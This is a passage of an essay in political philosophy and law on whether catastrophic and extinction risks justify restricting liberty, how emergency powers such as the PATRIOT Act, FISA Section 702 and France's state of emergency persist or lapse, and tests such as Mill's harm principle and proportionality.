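Changing the third assumption makes little difference. If the harm from control is −*c*·ln(1 − *x*), which grows without limit as control becomes total, then total control is never best, but the best level is still 0.998 when *RV*/*c* is 1,000,000. Most replies to the objection reject one of the other four assumptions.

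### Rights as constraints

If rights are constraints, as Nozick thought, they do not belong in this calculation. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he held that people may not violate a right even to protect other rights. For example, the police may not punish a man they know to be innocent, even if a mob will otherwise kill many people. On this view, some policies are impermissible whatever the value of *V*.

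Nozick left open whether people may break these constraints to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror". If they may not, a state must let humanity die out rather than wrongly detain one person for a day, which few people can accept. Many philosophers therefore think that a state may override rights once the stakes pass some threshold. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objected that any particular threshold looks arbitrary, since one more life at risk could make a forbidden act permissible.

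A threshold also fails to stop the swamping if it counts expected lives. Suppose a right yields when a million lives are at stake. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone now alive means an expected loss of 8,000 lives, which is too few for the right to yield. Including Huemer's future lives raises the expected loss to 100 million, well past the threshold. The threshold therefore offers real protection only if it requires a substantial probability of disaster or gives less weight to people who do not yet exist. But leaving future people out altogether needs an argument. Floris (2026) holds in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future* that distant future people already have a moral status as "expected persons", and with it at least some rights.

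Constraints are more useful for distinguishing between kinds of restriction. Nozick did not think people had a right to impose any risk they liked on others, but nobody could drive if every risk violated somebody's rights. He would let the state ban some risky activities if it compensated the people the ban disadvantaged. For people detained because they might become dangerous, he suggested a fenced area with resort hotels and recreation. A state that had to pay for such places would probably detain fewer people. It would owe much less compensation for banning people from making viruses at home.

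### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some of the expected losses that outweigh liberty come from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. One response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed doing this for anything less likely than one in 10,000. That was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such men do not usually worry about.

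The rule does nothing about large risks. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. If he is right, the expected death toll among people now alive could exceed a billion, which is alarming even without counting future generations or relying on tiny probabilities.

Buffon's rule might still exclude the last few restrictions, since each would reduce the risk only slightly. If *R* is one in six and *k* is 10, raising control from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 10,400, which the government should ignore under the rule. But raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 in a single law lowers the probability by about 1 in 7,600, which the government should count. The limit on state power then depends on whether a minister puts the restrictions in one law or several.

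Small risks also add up. If a hundred independent threats each have a probability of 1 in 20,000, a government that ignored them all would be ignoring a combined risk of about 0.5 per cent. Governments face this problem more than individuals do, because they set policy for many threats over many years. They are also more likely than individuals to make a difference. Partly for that reason, Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the case for giving weight to the distant future may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

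### Precaution against restrictions

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked strong forms of the precautionary principle, under which governments must forbid whatever might cause serious harm, even without proof that it will. He argued that this would rule out everything, including the precautions, because they can also cause serious harm. Strict testing keeps dangerous medicines off the market, but it also delays medicines that would save lives. Closing nuclear power stations prevents nuclear accidents but may lead to more coal smoke. Sunstein thought people overlook this because some dangers come to mind much more easily than others.

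The philosopher Neil Manson imagined that sharp cuts in carbon emissions might cause an economic depression that ended in nuclear war. The story is far-fetched, but someone who thinks the bare possibility of a climate catastrophe is enough to justify the cuts has no obvious reason to dismiss the possibility that they lead to nuclear war.

Sunstein's objection changes the model considerably. Suppose total control adds *t* to the probability of an equally bad outcome, such as permanent tyranny, and partial control adds a proportionate amount. As *V* grows, the cost in liberty stops mattering and the best level of control approaches:

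*x* = ln(*kR*/*t*) / *k*

Because *V* has dropped out, larger stakes no longer raise control without limit. If *R* is 5 per cent, *t* is 1 per cent and *k* is 10, control never rises above 0.39, even if trillions of lives are at stake. With the same *R* and *k*, any *t* above about 1 in 44,000 rules out total control.

But this stopping point protects liberty only by accident. If engineers designed a surveillance system that could not lead to tyranny or any other disaster, *t* would be zero and total control would be best again. Sunstein favoured a narrower principle, under which governments should pay special attention to the worst outcomes when they cannot estimate probabilities, while still considering the burdens of the precautions.

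### Liberty for the sake of liberty

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls tried to protect liberty more directly by allowing the state to limit it only for the sake of liberty itself. Under this rule, for example, the state may restrict freedom of conscience only when it reasonably expects tolerance to damage public order. It must base that expectation on evidence and reasoning that everyone can accept.

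H. L. A. Hart objected in 1973 to Rawls's rule that liberty may be limited only for the sake of liberty, because ordinary laws often limit it to prevent pain or distress. Rawls later clarified that the rule protects a list of basic liberties, such as freedom of thought, political speech and association, rather than every possible choice. A freedom tag that records every political meeting affects several of these liberties, while a licence for DNA machines affects none of them directly.

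Extinction would end all these liberties for everyone, so Rawls's rule permits restrictions that prevent it. If the liberty of future generations counts as much as that of the living, the stakes are as large as before, but *V* now measures liberty instead of lives.

### The freedom of future people

Schmidt (2023), in *The freedom of future people*, defends "long-term liberalism", which makes freedom a central goal of institutions, policies and social norms, and often gives particular weight to their effects on freedom in the distant future. He measures freedom by the options people have and how good those options are, and he counts people as free to do something only if they are able to do it. Freedom in this sense is broader than negative liberty, because an illness can reduce it without anyone interfering. He thinks most of his arguments would also work with negative liberty.

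Freedom matters now because people change their minds, learn by trying things and want to run their own lives, and it will presumably matter to later generations for the same reasons. They may also want lives very unlike ours, which makes it more important to leave their options open. There could be a great many of them, as Schmidt cites estimates by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that start at 100 trillion future people and rise much higher if humanity settles space.

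The resulting worry, which he calls the swamping objection, is that liberals would end up interfering with everyone alive "for the sake of a long and glorious future". He answers in part that the theory can take a milder form. It can look ahead hundreds or thousands of years rather than millions, treat the future as one priority among several, or add constraints on what the state may do. He also thinks some sacrifices of present freedom are plainly reasonable, as in climate policy.

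Schmidt's main answer is that protecting freedom now rarely conflicts with protecting it in the long term. His General Convergence claim is that concern for long-term freedom usually gives people strong reasons to protect freedom now. Institutions tend to persist, so free societies are likely to be followed by free ones, while unfree societies can entrench themselves, as when a small elite uses its wealth to capture the courts. Schmidt notes that promises of a few years of dictatorship followed by communist freedom have not turned out well.

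If this reply is right, the model's last listed assumption is false, because future people also lose liberty if the controls persist. Counting those people may multiply *V* by 12,500, but if the controls burden each of them as much as they burden us, it also multiplies *c* by 12,500, and the best level stays at 0.23.

Schmidt argues for Risk Convergence, the separate claim that most measures against catastrophic risk are likely to preserve or increase the freedom of people alive today. His first argument is practical: a pandemic or nuclear war would destroy a great deal of freedom, it could happen soon, and there are affordable ways to make it less likely. He cites Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman, who argue that such measures meet the American government's ordinary cost–benefit standards even if only near-term benefits count.

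The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that if humanity became infertile, much of what people do, from medical research to writing novels, would seem less worthwhile because no one would come after them. If he is right, lowering the risk of extinction improves the options people have now, which makes people freer by Schmidt's measure.

Schmidt's third argument relies on Ferretti's claim, in *Risk imposition and freedom* (2016), that exposing people to risk reduces their overall freedom even if the harm never happens. Schmidt imagines a partner who resolves to play Russian roulette with him in his sleep at some point in the year. As soon as the partner resolves to do this, Schmidt is less free, because he is less likely to be able to carry out any of his plans.

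Ferretti's idea makes it possible to compare risk and restriction in the same units. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone is 0.2 per cent a year. A person with a thirty-year plan then has a 94.2 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for those thirty years. Halving the risk raises this to 97 per cent. A measure that halved the risk by removing 1 per cent of people's options would leave them freer overall, but one that removed 10 per cent would not. Even eliminating the risk could not justify removing more than about 6 per cent. Protecting present freedom can therefore justify light, targeted restrictions, but nothing close to universal surveillance.

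### Germany's climate ruling

The German Federal Constitutional Court has applied a related idea to a period of decades rather than millennia. *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) summarises the court's ruling on a 2019 law that required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 55 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030, but left the years after that largely unplanned. The complainants, some of them children, argued that the law did too little.

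The Court found that the law threatened the complainants' future freedom, but not that the state had failed in its duty to protect life and health. Germany's constitution obliges the state to act against climate change, so the country can release only a limited amount of additional carbon dioxide. Nearly everything people do still involves some emissions, and the more the law allows now, the less is left for later. Suppose a country may emit 100 more units. If it emits 8 a year for ten years, it has 20 left and must then cut from 8 to zero in about five years. If it instead reduces its emissions steadily from 8 to 4 a year over those ten years, it has 40 left and about twenty years to reach zero.

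Germany's Federal Constitutional Court called fundamental rights "intertemporal guarantees of freedom" in its *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021). It held that one generation may not use up most of the carbon allowance with little sacrifice and leave the next with drastic restrictions. The Court let the 2030 emissions target stand but gave parliament until the end of 2022 to plan properly for the years after 2030.

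The Court refused to give climate protection absolute precedence over other constitutional interests. Parliament must balance them, although climate protection gains weight as the climate gets worse. The Court accepted that severe losses of freedom might one day be justified, and treated this as a reason to start early, while milder measures could still work. That reasoning could apply to other dangers that grow predictably. It is harder to apply to an engineered virus, because nobody can calculate how much more laboratory research could be allowed before it led to disaster.

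The ruling also protects fewer people than Schmidt's theory does. Bodle and Sina (2021), in *The German Federal Constitutional Court's decision on the Climate Change Act*, point out that the right to have the state protect one's life and health belongs to living people, not to future generations. Citizens also cannot use the ruling to demand whatever policy they like. The Court turned away complainants who wanted a speed limit on motorways, according to Verfassungsblog's *Ausgebremst* (2023). In January 2026 it also declined to hear a student who objected to paying pension contributions without expecting equivalent benefits later, according to Verfassungsblog's *Keine intertemporale Freiheitssicherung für den Sozialstaat* (2026).

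### Where present and future freedom could conflict

Schmidt does not claim that the best policy for the distant future is always the best one for the present. He also concedes that Scheffler's argument stops working once extinction is already very unlikely. Ferretti's argument has a similar limit. Suppose the annual risk of extinction is 1 in 10,000 and a strict system of control would reduce it to one in a million. For someone with a thirty-year plan, the chance of avoiding extinction would rise from 99.7 to 99.997 per cent, and it would be unreasonable to give up much freedom for that. But if the risks stayed constant, humanity's expected survival would rise from 10,000 years to a million. That benefit to future people might justify giving up a great deal of freedom now.

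Schmidt's way of adding up freedom makes this conflict worse. He notes that most measures of freedom have no negative values, so every additional person with any freedom raises the total. If 100 trillion people each had a tenth of the freedom people have now, the total would still be 1,250 times today's, and the extra weight he gives to people with little freedom would raise it further. Extinction scores zero, so by this measure a lasting police state is far better than a serious risk of extinction, and the swamping objection applies again. General Convergence does not prevent this, because it compares freer futures with less free ones, and here the alternative to the police state is extinction.

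One possible solution Schmidt discusses is to set a minimum level of freedom above zero and count additional lives as an improvement only if they exceed it. A future in which everyone lived under total control might then add nothing. Much would depend on where the minimum was set, which he does not settle. If respect for persons were the only reason to promote freedom, there would be little reason to create more free people. The case for preventing extinction would then be much weaker and would give less reason to limit the freedom of people alive now.

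Too much protection might also harm the future it is meant to secure. Maffettone and Muldoon (2020), in *On the Normative Relevance of Systemic Risk*, argue that a society with too little risk stagnates, because new ways of doing things no longer displace old ones. They mean risks that people cannot insure against, such as those of a changing economy, and a society does not need a risk of extinction to stay inventive. But a government cannot always tell which experiments are dangerous, and a rule strict enough to stop every dangerous one would also stop many harmless ones.

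The conflict is smaller when a restriction is temporary. Banning a laboratory technique for two years while scientists develop a vaccine takes little liberty from people now and almost none from later generations, provided the government lifts the ban on time.

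## Whether emergency powers are given back

A two-year ban does little harm to later generations only if the government lifts it after two years. Many civil libertarians expect that it won't. They argue that states gain powers in every crisis and give up only some of them afterwards, so people who accept a restriction in an emergency should expect to keep living under it. Past emergencies provide evidence both for and against this prediction.

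### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known version of this prediction in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of American government. A ratchet is a toothed wheel that turns one way and catches when it starts to slip back. Higgs divides each crisis into five stages:

1. Before the crisis, government grows at its normal rate.
2. The crisis begins, and government expands suddenly.
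3. Government stays near its peak while the crisis lasts.
4. The crisis ends, and government retreats part of the way.
5. Normal growth resumes, but from a higher level than government would otherwise have reached.

Suppose an index of government power is at 100 and normally grows by 2 per cent a year, which would take it to about 110 in five years. A crisis raises it to 160, and after five years it has fallen to 125. That is 13 per cent above where it would have been, and the gap lasts as long as growth continues at 2 per cent. If growth slowed to 1 per cent from then on, the gap would close in about thirteen years. The ratchet effect therefore depends both on how far government power falls when the emergency ends and on how it grows long afterwards.

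Higgs cares more about the scope of government than about its budget. A government that fights a war by hiring soldiers at market wages is doing more of what it already did. If it conscripts them, fixes prices or seizes raw materials, it takes over decisions people used to make for themselves. He thinks governments turn to such controls partly because the controls hide the cost of a policy. The wages a conscript loses appear in no budget, whereas taxpayers can see what they pay towards a war.

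Spending figures give the theory mixed support. American federal spending since 1800 seems to show ratchets after the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. Without war-related spending, only the ratchets after the First World War and the Depression remain clear, and they coincide with a lasting change in the growth rate of spending. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs answers that economists look for the effect in the wrong place. For example, he argues that service in the Second World War gave a generation of ambitious lawyers and academics contacts and a taste for power that shaped foreign policy for decades. Econlib's encyclopedia entry on the growth of government adds that the Social Security Act of 1935 gave the state new powers about two decades before it had much effect on spending.

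This answer makes the theory more plausible but harder to refute, because there is no agreed measure of the scope of government or of people's willingness to accept it. It is easier to trace what happened to a particular power.

The ratchet effect is different from function creep, which is the use of a power for purposes other than the one that justified it, as when police use road-toll cameras to follow a suspect. Function creep can happen without a crisis or a new power. The ratchet effect is also different from panic, which concerns how frightened people judge a danger. A legislature may repeal a panicked law within a year and keep a carefully considered one for decades. Slower debate would reduce panic but would not remove a sensible power that had outlived its purpose.

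### Why a power might outlast its purpose

Officials have a personal reason to keep powers they no longer need. Suppose ending a watch list would raise the chance of an attack next year from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. If an attack happens, nobody will know whether the list would have stopped it, so the minister who ended it may be blamed for any attack. The minister then faces up to a 1.1 per cent chance of blame, although the decision raised the chance of an attack by only 0.1 percentage points. People wrongly listed may never find out, so they are unlikely to blame a minister who keeps the list.

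The agency that runs the list has staff, contractors and a budget to defend, and it usually knows more about the programme than anyone who wants to close it. It also benefits from inertia, because repealing a law in the United States normally takes the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president. If each independently has a 60 per cent chance of wanting to end a power, all three will agree to repeal it about 22 per cent of the time, and it will survive the other 78 per cent. If the power instead expires unless all three renew it, and each has a 40 per cent chance of wanting to keep it, it will survive only about 6 per cent of the time.

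Some emergencies have remained in force because nobody ended them. In the 1970s, according to an essay at Bunk, a Senate committee found that 470 provisions of federal law gave the president extraordinary emergency powers, and that four obsolete proclamations of emergency were still in effect, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. This expiry date does little, because the president who holds the powers can also extend them. For more than four decades, presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared during the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

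Courts could end such powers, but judges tend to defer to the executive in a crisis, and their rulings can outlast the emergency. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in *Korematsu v. United States*. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, warned that a military order lasts no longer than the emergency, but that a court that approves one leaves behind a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon". The Court did not repudiate the decision until 2018.

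The legal scholar Eugene Volokh describes another way for powers to grow in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). One step can lower the cost of the next, as when a city that has bought street cameras can cheaply add face recognition. Suppose that the cameras cost $8 million and the face recognition another $2 million, and that the voters fall into four groups:

| Voters | Share | Cameras alone, $8m | Adding face recognition later, $2m | Both at the outset, $10m |
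|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want every security measure | 35% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Care only about the price | 25% | No | Yes | No |
| Accept cameras but not face recognition | 20% | Yes | No | No |
| Reject both | 20% | No | No | No |
| **Total in favour** | | **55%** | **60%** | **35%** |

The city would have voted down the whole system at the outset, but it adopts the system in two steps. Voters who wanted only the cameras helped bring about a system they thought worse than no cameras. They would have done better to vote against the cameras, which is why Volokh thinks slippery-slope arguments can be reasonable.

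He also argues that people come to think a practice acceptable because the law permits it. *Delineating the Dead Hand of the Past*, a review of Higgs's book, likewise argues that people accept wage and price controls more easily the second time because they have already lived under them. But familiarity can turn people against a power if they remember it as useless or cruel.

### Secrecy and the gatekeeper

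To end a power, people need to know whether the danger has passed and whether the power works. Sagar, who used an imaginary curfew to show how a government can hide the reasons for a restriction, explains why this is so hard to fix. Anyone can form an opinion on whether a threat makes a restriction necessary, but only the executive decides whether the evidence is too dangerous to publish. The executive therefore also determines whether anyone else's opinion is well informed. Sagar calls whoever decides whether to publish the evidence the gatekeeper.

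Sagar thinks most proposed remedies fail because the officials whom citizens want to check also control the evidence. Cost–benefit analysis depends on probabilities that officials supply, such as the chance that Saddam Hussein was building nuclear weapons. American courts may examine for themselves whether a document should stay secret, but they have sided with the government in nearly every case.

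The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISA Court) hears surveillance requests in secret, usually from the government's side alone. By the early 2000s it had apparently refused only one of more than 10,000 requests, but it is less passive than that figure suggests. Its presiding judge reported in 2013 that, over three months, the court's questions had led to substantive changes in about 24 per cent of the matters before it. The court may catch many mistakes, but only those it can detect from what the government tells it.

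The constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on oversight committees, with immediate access to every document. Sagar replies that legislators also tend to defer in a crisis, and that security chiefs, who owe their jobs to the executive, could mislead them. He argues that transferring the decision to an independent regulator would only create a new gatekeeper whom outsiders could not fully check. He considers a free and competitive press one of the best defences.

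His argument shows only that outsiders often can't tell whether officials are lying, not that officials usually lie. It applies mainly to intelligence work. Everyone knows when a curfew is in force, and independent scientists can check many of a government's claims about an epidemic.

### Posner and Vermeule's reply

In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), Posner and Vermeule deny that there is a ratchet. They argue that people who believe in it have never explained what lets powers rise in a crisis and then stops them from falling. It would be strange for legislators to keep granting powers that they knew the government would never return. Posner and Vermeule think that new technology and a changing population explain the long rise of presidential power better than a series of emergencies does. They add that individual rights may have expanded over the same period, a trend that believers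 in the ratchet overlook.

Several emergency powers in American history have ended. The Sedition Act of 1798, which the government used to prosecute its critics, expired in 1801. President Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, ended with the Civil War and its aftermath, and in 1866 the Supreme Court ruled that the army could not try civilians where ordinary courts were open. The government released the Japanese Americans it had interned, and in 1988 Congress apologised and paid them compensation. In 1971 Congress repealed a 1950 law that would have let the government detain suspected subversives in an emergency.

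The American Interest's *War Stories* (2006) goes further, arguing that American emergency measures have become milder with each crisis. It reports that the government rounded up fewer than 5,000 people after the attacks of September 2001, all of them foreigners, and released them within a few weeks. Both figures are too low. Cole counted more than 5,000, and the Justice Department's inspector general found that 762 immigrants detained in the investigation waited an average of 80 days for the FBI to clear them.

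Even so, mass detention has declined since the government interned about 120,000 Japanese Americans during World War II. This may be partly because the danger was smaller, since al-Qaeda, unlike the Civil War, did not threaten the country's existence. A state that can read people's messages may also have less need to detain them, so detentions could fall while other powers grew.

Posner and Vermeule also ask whether lasting change is bad. In *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004), they credit the Civil War with the emancipation of slaves and the Depression with social security. The Second World War brought many women into paid work, and governments have often extended the vote to people they had asked to fight. A crisis can unsettle an unjust arrangement that nobody could change in ordinary times.

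These are good reasons not to treat every lasting change as a loss, but they weaken the claim that there is no mechanism. If a crisis can overcome resistance to a reform that then lasts because people get used to it, a crisis can do the same for a power of detention. The behaviour of legislators is also less puzzling than it seems, because a legislator may happily grant a permanent power that will fall mainly on foreigners or an unpopular minority.

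Posner and Vermeule are right that emergencies do not always leave the state with more power. The record since 2001 shows some of the ways in which the powers that last differ from those that are given back.

### Secret searches under the USA PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. Section 213 allows police with a warrant to search a home and tell the occupants later, if telling them at once might, for example, lead someone to destroy evidence. Officials defended the Act as a response to terrorism, but the federal courts' annual reports show what police have mostly used these delayed-notice warrants for:

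| Year to 30 September | Requests, including extensions | Drug cases | Terrorism cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,970 | 3,034 (76%) | 37 (0.9%) |
| 2013 | 11,129 | 9,401 (84%) | 51 (0.5%) |

Requests nearly tripled in three years, while terrorism cases remained below 1 per cent of the total. The police were not breaking the law, since Section 213 covers any federal crime. Some appeals courts had also allowed similar searches before 2001. Although the pattern looks like an extreme case of function creep, the Act passed with wording much broader than the argument for it.

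Section 213 had no expiry date, unlike sixteen of the Act's other surveillance provisions. Congress made fourteen of those sixteen permanent in 2006. The other two let investigators demand business records and tap a suspect who kept changing phones. They lapsed in March 2020 when Congress and the president could not agree on renewal, and Congress has not restored them. The business-records provision had been the legal basis for the bulk collection of telephone records, which did little to stop attacks.

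The Act therefore provides evidence for both sides. Most of its powers lasted, including one that police use almost entirely for ordinary crime, but two lapsed because the law required Congress to vote on them again. Congress also narrowed Section 213 in 2006. Police normally had to tell occupants about a search within 30 days, and Congress required the reports that later revealed how police were using the section.

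### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act began as a secret emergency measure. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush let the NSA intercept some international communications without court orders. The *New York Times* revealed this in 2005. In 2008 Congress put a version of it into law as Section 702, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, with a shorter extension in between.

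Messages from Americans who write to those foreigners also end up in the database, and the FBI may search for them without a warrant. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that FBI staff had broken the search rules more than 278,000 times. In Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, a coalition of advocacy groups lists protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign among the targets of abuse. The groups also warn that artificial intelligence is making it cheaper to analyse Americans' data on a large scale, which is the kind of falling cost Volokh describes.

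The government can use a power less while keeping it. After the FBI tightened its rules, its reported searches for Americans' information fell from about 119,000 in 2022 to 57,000 in 2023 and 5,500 in 2024. But Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, which argues against the warrantless surveillance programme, describes a secret ruling in which the FISA Court criticised agencies for using filtering tools to find Americans' messages without logging this as a search. If that description is accurate, the official counts are too low.

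The ruling dates from 17 March 2026. Macon (2026), in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*, reports that the government missed the legal deadline of 13 September for declassifying it. Meanwhile, the administration was asking Congress to renew the programme, and the FBI's director was telling legislators that the bureau's searches complied with the rules more than 99 per cent of the time. This is a very clear example of Sagar's point, since the officials who wanted the power also controlled the document that might have changed legislators' minds.

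Congress nevertheless let Section 702 lapse at midnight on 12 June 2026. The House had voted 235 to 191 in April to renew it until 2029, but on 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the bill. Seven Republicans joined the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House then failed to pass a short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

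The surveillance did not stop when Section 702 lapsed, because existing court orders let it continue until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the director of national intelligence told a hearing in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal, in case internet companies began refusing to comply.

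In November 2026 supporters in both parties hoped to renew the law before the new Congress met in January, perhaps by attaching it to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expected the new Congress to pass a very different version. Opponents wanted a separate vote on whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages. The expiry date has given opponents a chance to bargain, but it has not yet ended the surveillance.

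### France's state of emergency

France fits Higgs's five stages more closely. On 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris, and the government declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law from the Algerian War. This allowed officials to search homes without a judge's approval, confine people to their homes for up to twelve hours a day, and ban gatherings.

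The police used these powers most heavily at the start. Human Rights Watch reported in February 2016 that more than 3,200 searches had led to only five terrorism-related investigations. The searches might still have disrupted plots or deterred plotters, but their value probably fell once the police had searched the obvious places.

Officials also used the powers to restrict protest. They put 24 environmental activists under house arrest around the United Nations climate conference in Paris. France's highest administrative court declined to suspend the orders in the cases it heard, reasoning that the police were too busy guarding against terrorism to deal with violent protests as well. Amnesty International counted 639 orders barring particular people from protests between November 2015 and May 2017, of which 574 concerned demonstrations against changes to labour law.

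President François Hollande said on 14 July 2016 that he would let France's state of emergency end later that month. That night a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Hollande reversed his decision, and parliament extended the state of emergency, although it had not prevented the attack. Parliament extended it six times in all, and it ended on 1 November 2017, after almost two years.

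By then a new law had put milder versions of some emergency powers into ordinary law:

| Power | Under the state of emergency | Under the law of October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches of homes | Officials could order them alone | A judge must approve them first |
| Limits on movement | Up to twelve hours a day at home | Suspects may have to stay within an area no smaller than their municipality, for up to a year in total |
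| Purpose | Any serious threat to public order | Preventing terrorism |

The searches and the limits on movement were supposed to expire at the end of 2020. Parliament extended them and then made them permanent in July 2021. France gave back the harshest powers and restored a judge's control over searches. But it kept more than it had before the attacks, in a form mild enough that few legislators felt much pressure to remove it. The ratchet effect concerns whether powers last, not whether keeping them is a mistake, and this law may have been justified because the government had reason to expect more attacks.

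### Pandemic restrictions

In the spring of 2020, governments confined billions of people to their homes, restricting movement more than any counter-terrorism law has. They later lifted almost all of these restrictions, so crises do not always leave lasting limits on liberty. England ended its last domestic Covid-19 restrictions in February 2022, and China abandoned mass lockdowns that December after rare public protests.

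Some governments ended up with less power than they had before the emergency. By 2023, at least 30 American states had passed laws limiting the authority of public health officials. Some of those laws may make the next epidemic harder to control, so cutting back powers can also be a mistake.

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, tracked whether governments broke democratic standards in responding to the pandemic, for example by discriminating against minorities or censoring the press. Its *Democracy Report 2021* found major violations in 9 democracies, moderate ones in 23, and violations of either kind in 55 autocracies. In *Pandemic Backsliding* (2021), Amanda Edgell and colleagues at V-Dem compared 144 countries and found no sign that death rates were lower where such violations occurred. Governments that censored journalists probably reduced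 liberty without making people safer.

A government can keep emergency powers by declaring a new emergency on different grounds, as Hungary's did in 2022. In May, days before the government's pandemic powers were due to expire, parliament amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could also justify rule by decree. The government immediately declared a new emergency over the war in Ukraine.

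Function creep occurred even where a government had promised to prevent it. Singapore said it would use data from its contact-tracing system only to trace infections. In January 2021 a minister disclosed that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, parliament limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, and the government closed the system in 2023.

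Research on earlier emergencies suggests that whether powers are given back depends heavily on a country's institutions. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracy was 75 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. Leaders who already want to weaken democracy may be more willing to declare emergencies, so the emergencies may not have caused all of the decline.

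The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found in *More Power to Government = More People Killed?* (2018) that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater emergency powers. They had not expected this, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments were using disasters as a pretext for gaining power. Human rights also suffered more where a government could declare an emergency more easily. Other differences between countries might explain part of these results, but the results still count against assuming that a stronger executive always protects people better.

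### Which powers last

Unlike most surveillance powers, lockdowns burdened nearly everyone, including legislators and their supporters, and cost so much that governments had to justify every extra week. People could see both the restrictions and the fall in infections. A secret search or a database query costs the government little, and the person it affects may never know. If the power falls mainly on foreigners, suspects or a minority, most voters have little reason to demand it back. Such powers tend to last, especially when they are useful for ordinary police work and nobody has to vote to renew them.

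Powers to prevent a catastrophe that a few people could cause would be hard to end for another reason. A pandemic visibly subsides, but a decade without a disaster would not show that the danger of an engineered virus had passed. A minister who proposed removing the controls would have little evidence to offer and would risk being blamed for a disaster far larger than the attack in Nice.

People might rebel against wearing Bostrom's freedom tag all day, as they did against lockdowns. They would be less likely to notice software that searched their messages for signs of a plot, and the police would soon have other uses for it. A licensing rule for DNA machines might also outlast its purpose, but it would have little effect on most people's lives.

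## Tests for a justified limit on liberty

Past emergencies give legislators good reason to decide how a power will end before they grant it. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several tests for whether to grant it at all. Some concern what a limit on liberty achieves, and others concern who may impose it and for how long.

### Mill's harm principle

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only "to prevent harm to others". By this test, friends may plead with a man who is drinking himself to death, but the police may not stop him for his own good. Mill added that preventing harm does not always justify force. Someone who wins a job disappoints every other applicant, but Mill thought society should accept this because open competition benefits people in general.

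The principle works well for assault and theft but gives less guidance about acts that only create a risk, such as driving fast or keeping a dangerous virus in a freezer. Mill thought that "a definite risk of damage" to others could justify interference. In his example, a newspaper could accuse corn dealers of starving the poor, but the state could punish someone who said the same thing to an angry crowd outside a dealer's house. He did not say how large the risk had to be. He also thought a power to prevent crime was much easier to abuse than a power to punish it, because governments could plausibly describe almost any legitimate freedom as making some crime easier.

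In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that the worse a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be before the state may act. He also thought the state should tolerate more risk from a useful activity than from a useless one. This approach is sensible for fast driving, but it turns Mill's harm principle into a weighing of risks against benefits. If the possible harm is extinction, even a minute risk could justify a ban. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued in 1999 that the harm principle no longer settled disputes, because people who wanted to ban drugs or pornography now also argued that these caused harm.

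Mill's readers also disagree about whose liberty the state may limit. D. G. Brown took him to mean that it may restrict only conduct that is itself harmful or dangerous to others. David Lyons disagreed, because Mill let the state compel people to testify in court, although a reluctant witness may have harmed nobody. Under universal surveillance, almost everyone the state watched would be harmless, so Brown's reading would rule it out. Lyons's reading would allow it if it prevented harm, but sets no limit on what the state may demand from harmless people.

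Mill proposed a fairly mild restriction on dangerous goods. He wrote that the state could ban poison if people used it only for murder, but that a ban would also burden people who wanted it for innocent purposes. He suggested that sellers ask what the poison was for and keep a register of the answer, the time of the sale, the quantity, and the buyer's name and address. This would take a few minutes and a little privacy from honest buyers. The register would provide evidence against a murderer, but it would do less to deter one who did not expect to survive.

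### The proportionality test

Courts in many countries use a proportionality test, in which judges ask four questions about a law that limits a right:

1. Does the law have a legitimate aim?
2. Does it help to achieve that aim?
3. Is it the mildest means that would be equally effective?
4. Is the benefit worth the loss of liberty?

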